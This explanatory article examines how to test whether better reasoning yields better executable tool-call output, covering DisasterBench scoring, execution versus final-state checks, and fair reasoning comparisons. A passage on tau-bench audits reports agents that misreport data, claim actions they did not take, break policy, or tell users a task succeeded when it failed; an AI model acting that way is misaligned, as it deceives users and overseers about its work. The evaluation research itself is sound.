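# Does better reasoning produce better executable output? How to test it, and what average accuracy hides

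## What it means for reasoning to carry over into output that runs

People increasingly use large language models, which are programs that generate text in response to a prompt, to operate other software. The model writes a database query, a request to a booking service, or a plan that another program carries out. Such text is *executable output*, meaning that a program must be able to run or consume it. A program that receives a misplaced value will generally use it, whereas a person reading an essay will overlook a misplaced word.

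Developers have worked hard to make models reason before they answer. *Reasoning optimisation* covers anything meant to make a model reason more or better first, whether by training, a prompt, a built-in thinking mode or a higher effort setting. Its best-known gains are on mathematics and science questions, where graders check only the final answer. Those gains may not carry over to executable output, since a model can reason well and then write the output badly. In *DisasterBench*, a May 2026 benchmark of plans for disaster-response software, Chen, Yin and colleagues argued that evaluators should measure the quality of reasoning together with *output controllability*, which is how reliably a model's output takes the required form, with the right values in the right places.

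### A flood forecast in three steps

Suppose an emergency planner supplies recent rainfall data for a district and asks how deep the flood water will be. Three tools from DisasterBench's pool can together answer the request. The first predicts rainfall, the second converts the prediction into a different data format, and the third calculates flood depth from the converted data. The correct plan runs them in that order and passes each result to the next tool.

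A model receives the request and descriptions of the tools. It first writes, correctly, that the flood tool cannot read a raw rainfall prediction, so the conversion has to come between the two. Then it writes the plan, numbering the steps from 0.

| Step | Tool | Input the step needs | Input the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rainfall prediction | The planner's data | The planner's data |
| 1 | Data conversion | Result of step 0 | Result of step 0 |
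| 2 | Flood depth | Result of step 1 | Result of step 0 |

Because one digit is wrong, the flood tool receives unconverted data. If the tool checks its input, the run stops with an error. Otherwise, it produces a flood map from data in the wrong form, and the map may look normal. A reviewer who judged the plan by its explanation would have approved it.

### How a model reasons before it answers

Language models produce text in *tokens*, units about the size of a short word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This process repeats, so what the model has already written influences what it writes next.

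*Chain of thought* makes use of this. It is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, sometimes because the prompt includes a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". In the flood example, the sentence about conversion is already in the text when the model starts on the plan, which makes a correct plan more likely without guaranteeing one. If x is the request and r the reasoning, the chance of a working output is

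P(works | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · P(works | x, r)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. The first factor is how often the model writes a given piece of reasoning, and the second is how often a working output follows it. An improvement in the first can disappear in the second. Take some invented numbers, and assume that unsound reasoning never leads to a working plan. A model reasons soundly in 60% of attempts and turns sound reasoning into a working plan 90% of the time, so 54% of its plans work. After some change to the model it reasons soundly in 80% of attempts, but only 65% of those lead to a working plan. Now 52% of its plans work, although the reasoning is plainly better.

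*Reasoning models* write long chains of thought without being prompted to. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer many times, a grader rewards the attempts that end correctly, and training makes the patterns behind those attempts more likely. How much this teaches the model about using tools depends on whether the training problems involved any.

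Many of these models reason in a *thinking mode*, a built-in phase separate from the visible answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, this phase can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers pay for these tokens but cannot read them in raw form through OpenAI's interface. Some models can also reason between tool calls.

*Reasoning effort* is a provider's setting for how much a model reasons and works on a task. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", and each model supports only some of them. According to *Effort*, Anthropic's guide to the setting for Claude models, effort applies to every token of a response, including tool calls. At low effort, Claude tends to make fewer calls and combine several operations in one. At high effort, it may make more calls and explain its plan before acting. Raising the effort can therefore change both how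 the model reasons and how it acts, so a different result may not come from the reasoning alone. Some models also don't allow reasoning to be turned off. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reject the setting "none".

### How output reaches a program

A *tool call* is a structured message in which the model names a tool and supplies the values the tool needs. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. An application sends the model a request with a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application's code executes it, the application sends the result back, and the model either replies or makes another call. Because the application executes the call, its code is the last place to stop a bad one. Tools can act on real systems. OpenAI's examples include looking up the weather and issuing a refund for a lost order.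 A refund call with the wrong order number has the same form as one with the right number, so an application that checks only the form will pay out the wrong refund. Chen and colleagues warn that in emergencies, wrongly bound values could lead to unsafe or misleading results.

Developers specify what a tool accepts with a *schema*, a formal description of the fields and types that a structured output must have. The usual notation is JSON, a text format for data, with named fields between braces. A schema for the flood plan might require a whole number for the step, a tool name from a fixed list, and text that identifies the input.

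The simplest way to apply a schema is to put it in the prompt and check the output. *JSON mode* is an interface setting that forces the output to be valid JSON but does not enforce a particular schema, so a plan with a missing field is still accepted. Strict schema enforcement, which OpenAI calls strict mode for tool calls, also requires the right fields and types.

Behind strict enforcement lies *constrained decoding*, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the required grammar. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates it with a schema that has a single numeric field called "value". At the start of the output an opening brace is legal. Once the model has written `{"val`, another opening brace would break the format, so the software sets its probability to zero. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, state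 the rule in a form equivalent to this:

p_constrained(next token | text so far) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · 1[token is valid]

The last term is 1 for a legal token and 0 for any other, and the sign ∝ means that the software rescales the probabilities of the legal tokens to add up to 1. The rule works one token at a time and does not account for whether the remaining tokens lead to a sensible ending.

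This secures form very well, except when the model refuses or the output hits a length limit before it finishes. On OpenAI's own 2024 test of complicated schemas, an older GPT-4 model scored under 40%. A model with extra training on schemas scored 93%, and constrained decoding raised that model's score to 100%. However, enforcement does little to make the content correct. In the flood plan, the constraint allows both "result of step 0" and "result of step 1". Enforcement can even hide a problem. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* cautions that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the user's input has nothing to do with it, and may invent the contents.

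A stricter schema can catch more errors. OpenAI recommends designing schemas so that invalid states are impossible to write. For example, a schema that let the flood tool accept only data labeled "converted rainfall" would block the error in the table. But its designer would have to foresee that error, and nobody can do that for every combination of tools.

### The levels an output must pass

"Correct output" bundles together several conditions, and the flood plan could fail at any of them.

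| Level | The output passes if | How the flood plan could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parses | A program can read it | A closing bracket is missing |
| 2. Fits the schema | It has the required fields and types | A step number is spelled out as a word |
| 3. Names the right tools | The necessary tools appear in a workable order | The conversion tool is absent |
| 4. Binds the right values | Files, places and dates match the request | The rainfall file is for a neighbouring district |
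| 5. Links steps correctly | Each step takes the right earlier result | The flood tool takes the result of step 0 |
| 6. Runs | Every tool accepts its input and finishes | The flood tool rejects the data |
| 7. Achieves the goal | The result answers the request | The map omits the streets that the planner asked about |

Software can check levels 1 and 2 without any information about floods. Levels 3 to 5 need a reference plan or an expert, and levels 6 and 7 need an actual run. A plan can fail one level and still pass a later one, because a plan with a wrong value may run without errors, and a plan that departs from the reference may still achieve the goal. Researchers also define the levels differently. Chen and colleagues classify a wrong reference to an earlier step under parameter binding, which merges part of level 5 into level 4. They compare plans with a reference plan but never run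 them, so their results don't cover levels 6 and 7.

Reasoning can most obviously help at level 3, where the model has to infer that the flood tool needs converted data. If it writes that inference down, it can use it. Reasoning can also help with values that the request does not state outright, as when "tonight" has to become a date and a range of hours. If the model sees the result of each call before making the next, instead of writing the whole plan at once, reasoning between calls gives it a chance to notice an error and repair the plan, which helps at levels 6 and 7.

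Reasoning has much less to add at levels 1 and 2, since constrained decoding meets them with less compute, and it can cause simple failures. Explanatory prose can appear where the program expects only JSON. Reasoning can also use up the whole token allowance before the model produces any visible output, and the developer then pays for an empty response. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when developers first experiment with its reasoning models. A test with a small limit would record failures that are unrelated to how well the model plans.

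The effect of reasoning is harder to predict at levels 4 and 5. These levels require exact copying, and a long chain of thought can fill up with drafts that the model has since abandoned. The flood error could arise this way. In a first draft without the conversion tool, the flood tool correctly takes the result of step 0. The model then realises that it needs a conversion and inserts the new step, but leaves the old reference unchanged. A chain of thought could also prevent this mistake by spelling out that step 2 takes the result of step 1. We can't tell by argument alone which happens more often. Level 3 has a smaller version of the same problem, since a model that deliberates longer may add unnecessary tools.

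### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of reasoning and structured output often mix up three claims that need separate experiments: that requiring a format makes a model reason worse, that reasoning makes it follow the format less reliably, and that reasoning training changes how it acts.

Formats harm reasoning if a model gives worse answers when it has to present them in JSON or a similar format. Researchers can test this by varying the format and scoring the answers. Lee and colleagues did so for mathematics, science, logic and writing, and named the loss the format tax; most of the recent closed models in their study showed little or none. They wanted to measure reasoning independently of format, so when an output in their reasoning tests failed to parse, they recovered the answer by other means. A missing bracket therefore did not necessarily lower a model's score. This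 method suited their question, but it means the study cannot show whether reasoning damages the format.

To test the reverse claim, *reasoning harms formats*, a researcher keeps the required format fixed, varies the reasoning, and scores the structured output. Chen and colleagues call it *instruction clash* when written reasoning interferes with producing structured output. Their main example is a model that produced far fewer correct plans when it reasoned in writing first. The two claims may share a cause, since both groups of researchers point to a model having to reason and satisfy a format in the same response. A study that scores only one of the two will find damage only in that one.

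*Reasoning training changes how a model acts* concerns what the model learned beforehand. A model with such training might call tools more often, or call one when no suitable tool exists, in messages that satisfy the schema. Neither constrained decoding nor moving the reasoning into a separate phase would help. The clean test is to compare a model before and after the training, using the same prompts and tools. Providers' advice about effort settings is related, but it concerns models that are already trained. For example, Anthropic warns that maximum effort can lead Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink some structured-output tasks, but gives no figures.

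## Scoring an executable output step by step

Testing any of these claims requires scoring the output, and two reasonable scoring methods can rate the same plan differently. DisasterBench is a good first example because its scoring rules are simple enough to apply by hand.

### The tasks in DisasterBench

Chen and colleagues collected 26 published tools for disaster work, including landslide mapping, crowd counting and flood prediction. Several are easy to confuse, such as the object detectors for fog and for low light, or the anomaly detectors for forests and for cities. Experts then drew up 81 permitted links between tools and types of data. Passing a result from one tool to the next takes two links. In the flood plan, one link runs from the rainfall tool to "predicted precipitation" and another from there to the conversion tool. No link runs from predicted precipitation straight to the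 flood tool, so the plan needs the conversion.

The researchers derived 233 tasks from these links, with plans of 1 to 9 steps (2.53 on average). Thirty-five tasks need a single tool, 166 need a chain of tools, and 32 branch, so that one result feeds several later steps. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote a request to go with each plan, in the voice of a practitioner who knows the goal but not the tools. Experts reviewed each request and its plan twice. The 14 models tested, from the small Ministral-3B to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, received the request and the descriptions of all 26 tools, but not the links. Each model planned every task under five prompting methods, for a total of 16,310 plans.

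Every task has exactly one reference plan, although the links sometimes allow more than one route. For example, the crowd-counting tool, which is built for bad weather, accepts either an ordinary photograph or one that another tool has cleaned up, so a request to count people in a rainy scene has two permitted routes. The wording of the request or the instruction to use as few tools as possible may make clear which route the experts wanted. If neither does, a model can lose the point for a plan that would have worked.

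### Four scores for one plan

A step in a DisasterBench plan has six fields: its number, the tool, the inputs, the outputs, the earlier step it depends on, and the particular results it takes from that step. If the model's plan and the reference differ in length, all four scores are 0. Otherwise, with 1[…] equal to 1 when the condition holds at every step and 0 when it does not:

- Tool accuracy: A = 1[step number and tool match]
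- Parameter accuracy: Param = A · 1[inputs and outputs match]
- Dependency accuracy: Dep = A · 1[dependencies and their contents match]
- Exact match: EM = Param · Dep

A model's result on each measure is the share of the 233 tasks on which it scores 1. The formulas nest, so a plan that scores 1 on exact match also scores 1 on parameter accuracy and dependency accuracy, and a plan that scores 1 on either of those also scores 1 on tool accuracy. Neither parameter accuracy nor dependency accuracy implies the other, but they overlap in practice because a step that uses an earlier result names it in its inputs with a placeholder that contains the earlier step's number. A model that gets the number wrong will usually get it wrong in both the step's inputs and its dependencies.

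Unlike many other evaluations, these scores give no partial credit within a plan. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, defines tool selection accuracy as the number of steps with the right tool divided by the number of steps. Suppose a model writes ten three-step plans, each with one wrong tool. It scores 67% by the survey's formula and 0% on tool accuracy in DisasterBench. Anyone comparing "tool accuracy" across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

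### Right tools, wrong plan

The difference between tool accuracy and exact match is the share of tasks in which a model chose all the right tools but still wrote a wrong plan. The gap was widest for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, when it answered without written reasoning. Its tool accuracy was 60.94% and its exact match was 38.63%. It named the right tools in the right order in 142 tasks, but 52 of those plans had a mistake in another field. The gap was positive for every model under every prompting method, but it was usually much smaller, averaging 7 to 9 percentage points.

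Chen and colleagues also tested a simple program that received the complete correct list of tools for each task and filled in the parameters at random. Its tool accuracy was 100% by design, and its exact match was 0%. This confirms that having the right tools is not enough for an exact match. It is weak evidence of how hard the parameters are for a language model, which can copy file names from the request. Llama-3.3-70B filled in everything correctly in 90 of the 142 plans where it had the right tools.

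### Finding the first point of failure

The *first point of failure* in a failed plan is the earliest step that departs from the reference, together with the type of error at that step. The procedure below finds it.

1. If the model produced nothing, report an empty output. If the output cannot be read as a JSON list, report a format error.
2. Compare the two plans from step 0 to the end of the shorter one. At each step, check the step number, then the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the dependencies, then their contents. Stop at the first difference.
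3. If all the compared steps match, compare the lengths. Report an early stop if the model's plan is too short and extra steps if it is too long.

A wrong tool counts as a *tool mismatch*, any other difference in stage 2 as a *parameter-binding error*, and a problem in stage 1 or 3 as a *structural error*.

Here is the procedure applied to the faulty flood plan, in which the flood tool takes the result of step 0 but needs the result of step 1.

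| Check | Step 0: rainfall | Step 1: conversion | Step 2: flood depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Tool | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Inputs and outputs | Match | Match | Differ: result of step 0, not step 1 |
| Dependencies | Match | Match | Not reached |
| Contents of dependencies | Match | Match | Not reached |

The verdict is a parameter-binding error at step 2. The plan scores 1 on tool accuracy and 0 on the other three measures. Its dependency field is also wrong, but the procedure stops before checking it. This probably explains why dependency errors make up less than 2% of first failures under every prompting method. The low figure does not mean that models rarely connect steps incorrectly.

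Suppose the model leaves out the conversion and writes only two steps, rainfall and flood depth. Step 0 matches, but at step 1 the reference has the conversion tool and the model has the flood tool, so the verdict is a tool mismatch. The plan is also too short, but the procedure compares lengths only when every earlier check has passed. A missing or unnecessary step in the middle of a plan therefore counts as a tool mismatch, and "early stop" and "extra steps" apply only to steps missing or added at the end.

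Of the 8,523 failed plans, 48.8% had a tool mismatch, 35.8% had a parameter binding error, and 15.4% had a structural error. Chen and colleagues interpret the tool mismatch share as evidence that models struggle to tell similar tools apart. That must explain some of these failures, but an unknown number are plans with a step missing or added. Format errors made up at most 0.2% of failures under any prompting method, even though the researchers only asked for JSON in the prompt and did not enforce the format.

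The second figure, 35.8%, overstates the share of failed plans that correcting the parameters alone would fix, because a plan whose first error is a wrong input can also name a wrong tool later. For Llama-3.3-70B without written reasoning, 72 plans first failed on parameters, and only 52 of them had the right tools throughout. Averaged over all models and prompting methods, tool accuracy exceeds exact match by 7.7 points, while 52.3% of all plans failed. Better parameters alone would therefore have turned only about 15% of the failures into exact matches.

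The first departure from the reference is not always the error that would break the plan. Inputs must match the reference exactly, so the right file under a slightly different path would presumably count as an error at step 0 and hide a serious mistake at step 2.

### Longer plans fail more often

Exact match fell steeply as plans grew longer, for every model and prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model in the test, was nearly perfect on single-step tasks but got 53% to 61% of the four-step tasks right, depending on the prompting method.

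An all-or-nothing score tends to fall as plans get longer, even if each step is no harder. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a plan of T steps right with probability p^T. A score of 53% to 61% on four steps corresponds to a p of 85% to 88%. Gemini did much better than that on single steps, so a step inside a long plan must be harder to match than a step on its own. One reason is that only longer plans have links between steps to get wrong. Longer plans may also leave more room for valid routes that differ from the reference, in which case part of the drop comes from the scoring. We can't separate these two effects using the published scores.

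There is also little evidence on long plans, since only three tasks have five or more steps. The published counts by length (35 tasks with one step, 167 with two to four, and three with five or more) add up to 205, not 233, so it is unclear how many tasks some of the averages cover.

### Matching a reference, running the plan, or checking the result

Chen and colleagues never ran the plans, so they did not test whether the tools would accept the files, whether a plan that differed from the reference would still have worked, whether the model could have recovered after an error message, or whether the finished map would have helped the planner. Researchers can investigate these questions by executing the calls or by checking the state of the system after the model has finished. Some variants of the flood plan would score differently under these two methods than under comparison with the reference,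 and the two methods would also disagree with each other on some variants.

| What happens | Matches the reference? | Every call runs? | Right final state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flood tool gets unconverted data and rejects it | No | No | No |
| The flood tool gets unconverted data and accepts it | No | Yes | Only if the check is too lax to compare water depths |
| The rainfall file is for a neighbouring district | No | Yes | Only if the check is too lax to compare water depths |
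| The flood tool rejects the first call and the model repairs it | No | No | Yes |
| Another valid sequence of tools gives the same map | No | Yes | Yes |

Matching a model's calls against a reference takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But a strict match can fail a correct output, and a lenient one can pass an incorrect output. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026), a benchmark paper, gives the example of a request whose reference is a single call that adds 20 units to a tank. A model that makes two calls of 10 units reaches the same state but fails a strict match. A model that adds 20 units and then another 10 passes a lenient match because it made the reference call, but the tank now holds too much.

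Running a plan's calls makes it possible to score the plan without a reference. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as executable if the tool exists, the arguments fit its schema, the necessary conditions hold at that moment, and any earlier result it refers to is present and of the right type. It records the position of the first call that fails. This resembles the first point of failure, which marks where a plan departs from a reference, but a plan can depart at step 0 and still run without a failed call.

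Their results show why scoring only the final outcome is not enough. They took 200 tasks from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a plan and then follow it. The model completed 94% of the tasks, but every call worked in only 47% of the runs. At least one call failed in the other 106 runs, and the model still finished the task in 88% of those. When a second component checked the plan before execution, the success rate stayed at 94%, and the share of runs in which every call worked rose to 94%. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of a failed call. A failed lookup wastes a second, but a failed call in a system that makes payments may leave an order half processed. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether calls run does not catch every error, because a call that runs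 may still do the wrong thing.

The third approach ignores the calls and compares the final state of a database or file system with a target. τ-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, popularised this method. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which examines such benchmarks, a τ-bench task counts as solved if the interaction ends in a state equivalent to the one the reference calls would produce. Newer benchmarks have loosened the target further. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) accepts any of a set of final states, provided the agent hasn't changed anything it should have left alone. *ClawForge* (2026) runs command-line tasks and applies task-specific checks to the resulting state.

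A final-state check is only as reliable as its target. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed the full records of 496 runs on four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). In one of these, on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything, and it passed because the target state was an unchanged database. In another, a customer cancelled two flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent made all five expected calls and correctly answered $708, but it failed because the check looked for "1628" in the reply, a total that still included the cancelled flights.

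The 18.5% is rough. The auditors ran only one model on each benchmark, and they were introducing their own benchmark, on which they report 95.5% agreement with experts. But the individual cases are easy to verify, and they show why it helps to read a sample of passes and failures before trusting any automatic score.

An agent can also reach the right state by improper means. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for successful τ-bench runs in which the agent had broken a policy, misreported data, claimed an action it had not taken, or ignored what the user wanted. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one such violation. GPT-5 graded the runs, and the researchers checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of them. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61%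 on ordinary success, but lost by 16% to 27% once the researchers discounted improper successes. In the opposite problem, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls "false success", the agent tells the user that all went well but the final state is wrong.

A model that does well on one kind of test may not do well on another. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, reports that three publicly released models scored comparatively well on BFCL but not correspondingly well on τ²-Bench.

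Two newer disaster benchmarks partly fill the gap that DisasterBench leaves. *GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) has 2,921 tasks on flood routing, building damage and similar problems, with 18 tools and an average of five tool calls per task. Its reference answers come from running the analysis, and it scores both the final answer and the steps. *GeoFaham* (2026) has only 40 tasks, based on 17 real disaster records, and judges results without a rigid reference. Its system beat general-purpose coding agents mainly by choosing better data and handling place and time better, with a smaller advantage in writing correct code. If this holds more widely, testing whether the code runs will miss most of what separates a good analysis from a bad one for strong agents.

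### Scoring the reasoning separately

All the scores so far measure what the model did. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot detect when an agent reaches a correct output through flawed reasoning. To find out whether better reasoning produces better output, a tester must also score the reasoning itself.

The most direct way is to read the model's chain of thought and grade it. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, recruited 21 people to do this for six reasoning models on 100 programming tasks. They graded 3,772 steps, with three people per task, and judged whether the reasoning was efficient, logically consistent and complete. Incompleteness was the most common fault, at 44.5% of the problems they found, most often because the model had not considered unusual inputs. But completeness was only weakly related to whether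 the code worked. The rank correlation was about 0.2 in size on hard tasks and 0.1 on the rest, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. So a tester cannot rely on the grade of a chain of thought to judge the quality of the output.

A deeper difficulty with this method, as Xue and colleagues note, is that a chain of thought does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer. A model could choose the flood tool because similar requests in its training data used it, and then write a plausible justification. Xue and colleagues also prompted all the models to present their reasoning in labeled steps to make it readable, so the graders judged a presentation written on request. With some commercial models there is no alternative, because the developer hides the raw reasoning.

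A second method is to ask for the answer in ordinary prose instead of the executable format. The tester asks which tools the flood request needs, in what order, and what input each one requires, and an expert marks the reply. If the model explains this correctly but cannot produce a working plan, the problem lies in the output. The method is practical because it needs no access to the chain of thought. However, the prose answer comes from a separate attempt with a different prompt, so it doesn't show what went wrong in the attempt that failed. Readers also tend to overlook ambiguity in prose. "Convert the rainfall prediction and run the flood model on it" sounds right, but "it" could mean either the prediction or the converted data, and the faulty plan confuses the two.

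Using another model as the grader saves labor but adds noise. LiveMCPBench, one of the four benchmarks in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, has a model write new grading criteria each time and then apply them. The auditors ran the same 95 tasks 23 times with the same agent, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent's own behavior also varied between runs, so the grader explains only part of the spread. A tester can measure that part by having the grader score the same answers several times.

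The third method is to ask for both the output and the rule behind it. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. They gave the puzzles to three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4), sometimes as images and sometimes as text in which numbers stood for colors. The models had to return a JSON object containing the finished grid and a rule in plain language. A grid counted as correct only if every cell matched.

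The team then sorted the rules by hand into three classes: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the color in the middle of the row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values and return the second smallest of them. This rule fitted all the examples and happened to give the right answer, though it ignored position.

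With text input and access to Python, o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that human participants achieved with images. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for the humans. The human figure is less certain, because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for roughly 19% of their correct grids. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini's corresponding figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore have overrated the models' reasoning with text and underrated it with images.

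In over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, following the stated rule would produce the model's grid, even when both were wrong. This makes the rule better evidence than an explanation with no such link to the output. It still doesn't prove that the model used the rule, since a model could find the grid first and then describe it. Grading the rules also takes judgment. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of a sample, and the researchers know of no automatic way to do the sorting. Results also vary between attempts. Over three runs of the same puzzles, only a little more than half kept the same class of rule each time. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing rates over many tasks than for diagnosing one failure.

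This approach transfers fairly easily to executable output. For the flood plan, a tester could ask the model to state, for every step, what kind of data the tool needs and which earlier step supplies it. An expert could prepare the correct statements in advance. Writing these statements is itself a form of reasoning and may change the plan, so the tester should request them in every condition of an experiment or in none.

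### Sound reasoning and usable output

A tester who judges both the reasoning and the output of an attempt can place it in one of four groups. Ordinary accuracy counts only the attempts in the "usable" column below.

The ConceptARC results show how large the two mixed groups can be. With images, o3 stated the intended rule for 192 puzzles but produced only 140 correct grids, so at least 52 attempts combined the intended rule with a wrong grid. With text, about a fifth of all its attempts combined a correct grid with an unintended or wrong rule. Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules mistakes, because those rules fit the examples. But it is reasonable to class them as unsound for software that has to handle new requests, because a rule that works by coincidence may fail on the next input.

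| | Usable output | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The model explains that the flood tool needs converted data, and the plan supplies it | The explanation is the same, but the plan gives the flood tool the result of step 0 |
| **Unsound reasoning** | The model thinks the conversion only renames the file, but includes it out of habit, and the plan works | The model thinks the flood tool can read raw predictions, and leaves out the conversion |

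## Setting up a fair comparison between more and less reasoning

After choosing a scoring method, a tester can run the same tasks with more and with less reasoning and compare the results. Any other difference between the two conditions may be the real cause of a gain or a loss. Testers commonly vary reasoning in five ways, some of which change much more than the reasoning. The last row of the table refers to checkpoints, which are saved copies of one model from different points in its training.

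| Way of varying reasoning | What else can change | What a difference in scores can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for chain of thought | Wording and examples in the prompt | Whether written reasoning before the output helps |
| Thinking mode on or off | Little, if "off" really stops the reasoning | Whether the thinking phase helps this model |
| Effort setting | Number of tool calls, amount of checking | Which setting works best for this model |
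| Two separately released models | Training data, size, design, age | Which model is better |
| Checkpoints before and after reasoning training | Anything else in the added training | Whether the training changed how the model acts |

### Which comparisons isolate reasoning

Switching a model's thinking mode on and off usually comes closest to a fair comparison. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes how this works in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. When thinking is off, the software inserts an empty thinking block before the model starts to write, which signals that no reasoning should follow. The model and the request stay the same. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested three models on tool selection with thinking on and off and found no overall gain from thinking.

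A model with thinking turned off may still reason in its visible answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended mathematics. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its open-ended answers. The researchers then told the models to answer without any reasoning. On the open-ended questions, the share of answer-only responses rose from almost zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the researchers forced four of the models to begin with the answer, accuracy fell from 84% to 33%. Part of that drop occurred because the scoring ignored later corrections, but much of the models' accuracy with thinking off had evidently depended on visible reasoning.

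A tester who switches thinking off and sees no change may therefore have compared hidden reasoning with visible reasoning. Lei and colleagues did not test tool calls, and a prompt that asks only for JSON leaves less room for prose, but a sample of outputs from the "off" condition is still worth reading. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Flash has no true "off" condition, since it still reasons a little at its lowest setting. The paper also reports how many reasoning tokens the providers billed per call, which is useful for checking whether two settings differed.

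An effort setting also keeps the model fixed, but developers build it in different ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the prompt, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 learned its levels through penalties for exceeding a token budget. "High" in one model is therefore a different treatment from "high" in another, so only comparisons within a model make sense. A better score at high effort may come from the reasoning or from extra tool calls, a distinction that matters to a researcher who wants to know the cause but hardly to a developer who only has to pick a setting.

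A chain-of-thought prompt puts the reasoning in the same response as the output. This makes it the right way to study instruction clash, but the result may not apply to models that reason in a separate phase.

Comparing two released models gives much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues treat DeepSeek-V3.2 as the base model for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. When asked for the plan directly, V3.2 got 57.94% of plans right and R1 got 54.08%, which they cite as a case where extended reasoning did not help. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December 2025, after further training and design changes. V3.2 also has a thinking mode. Any of these differences could explain the gap of nine tasks. Running V3.2 with its thinking mode on and off would have been a better test.

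Comparing checkpoints can show whether reasoning training changes how a model acts, but only if nothing else in the added training differs. In *From Language to Action in Arabic*, Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on tool calls, then trained it further on 12,000 examples with written reasoning before each call. The first version named the right tool 62% to 76% of the time, depending on the dialect, and the reasoning version did so 99.2% of the time. Some of that gain may come from the additional training itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

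The reasoning may have helped, but the two figures don't show it. The second round of training also included extra examples in which no tool was needed, added to discourage unnecessary calls. The researchers scored the reasoning version on only 240 of the 5,079 requests in the full test set. A fair control would be another copy of the first model, given the same second round of training without the reasoning text and scored on the same requests.

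### What to hold fixed

Even when the model stays the same, small differences in the set-up can produce an apparent effect of reasoning. Limits on output length are among the most damaging, because they mostly hurt the condition that reasons more. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, measured this with two gpt-oss models on multiple-choice questions. They let each model finish at low or medium effort, cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length, and then had the model choose an answer from each piece of reasoning. The lower effort levels scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher.

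These figures alone make more reasoning look harmful, so Carlon and colleagues also stopped all runs at 512 tokens and separated the finished runs from the unfinished ones. Most of lower effort's advantage came from questions on which only the lower-effort run had finished. Where both were still reasoning, the differences were small and went in both directions. High effort could be more accurate if it had enough tokens to finish.

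A token limit that looks generous may still be too low. Qwen3-14B was still reasoning after 8,192 tokens in 18.7% of its runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DisasterBench had the same limit for each response, and Chen and colleagues did not record token counts. Truncation was probably rare, though, because it would have caused format errors, and there were hardly any.

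In tool-calling tests, truncation can look like a change in behavior. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Qwen3-8B called a tool in 84% of tasks about molecules with thinking off, but in only 12% with thinking on and a limit of 2,048 thinking tokens. The limit, rather than thinking itself, may explain much of this difference, because it cut off 84% of the model's thinking in a version of the tasks without tools.

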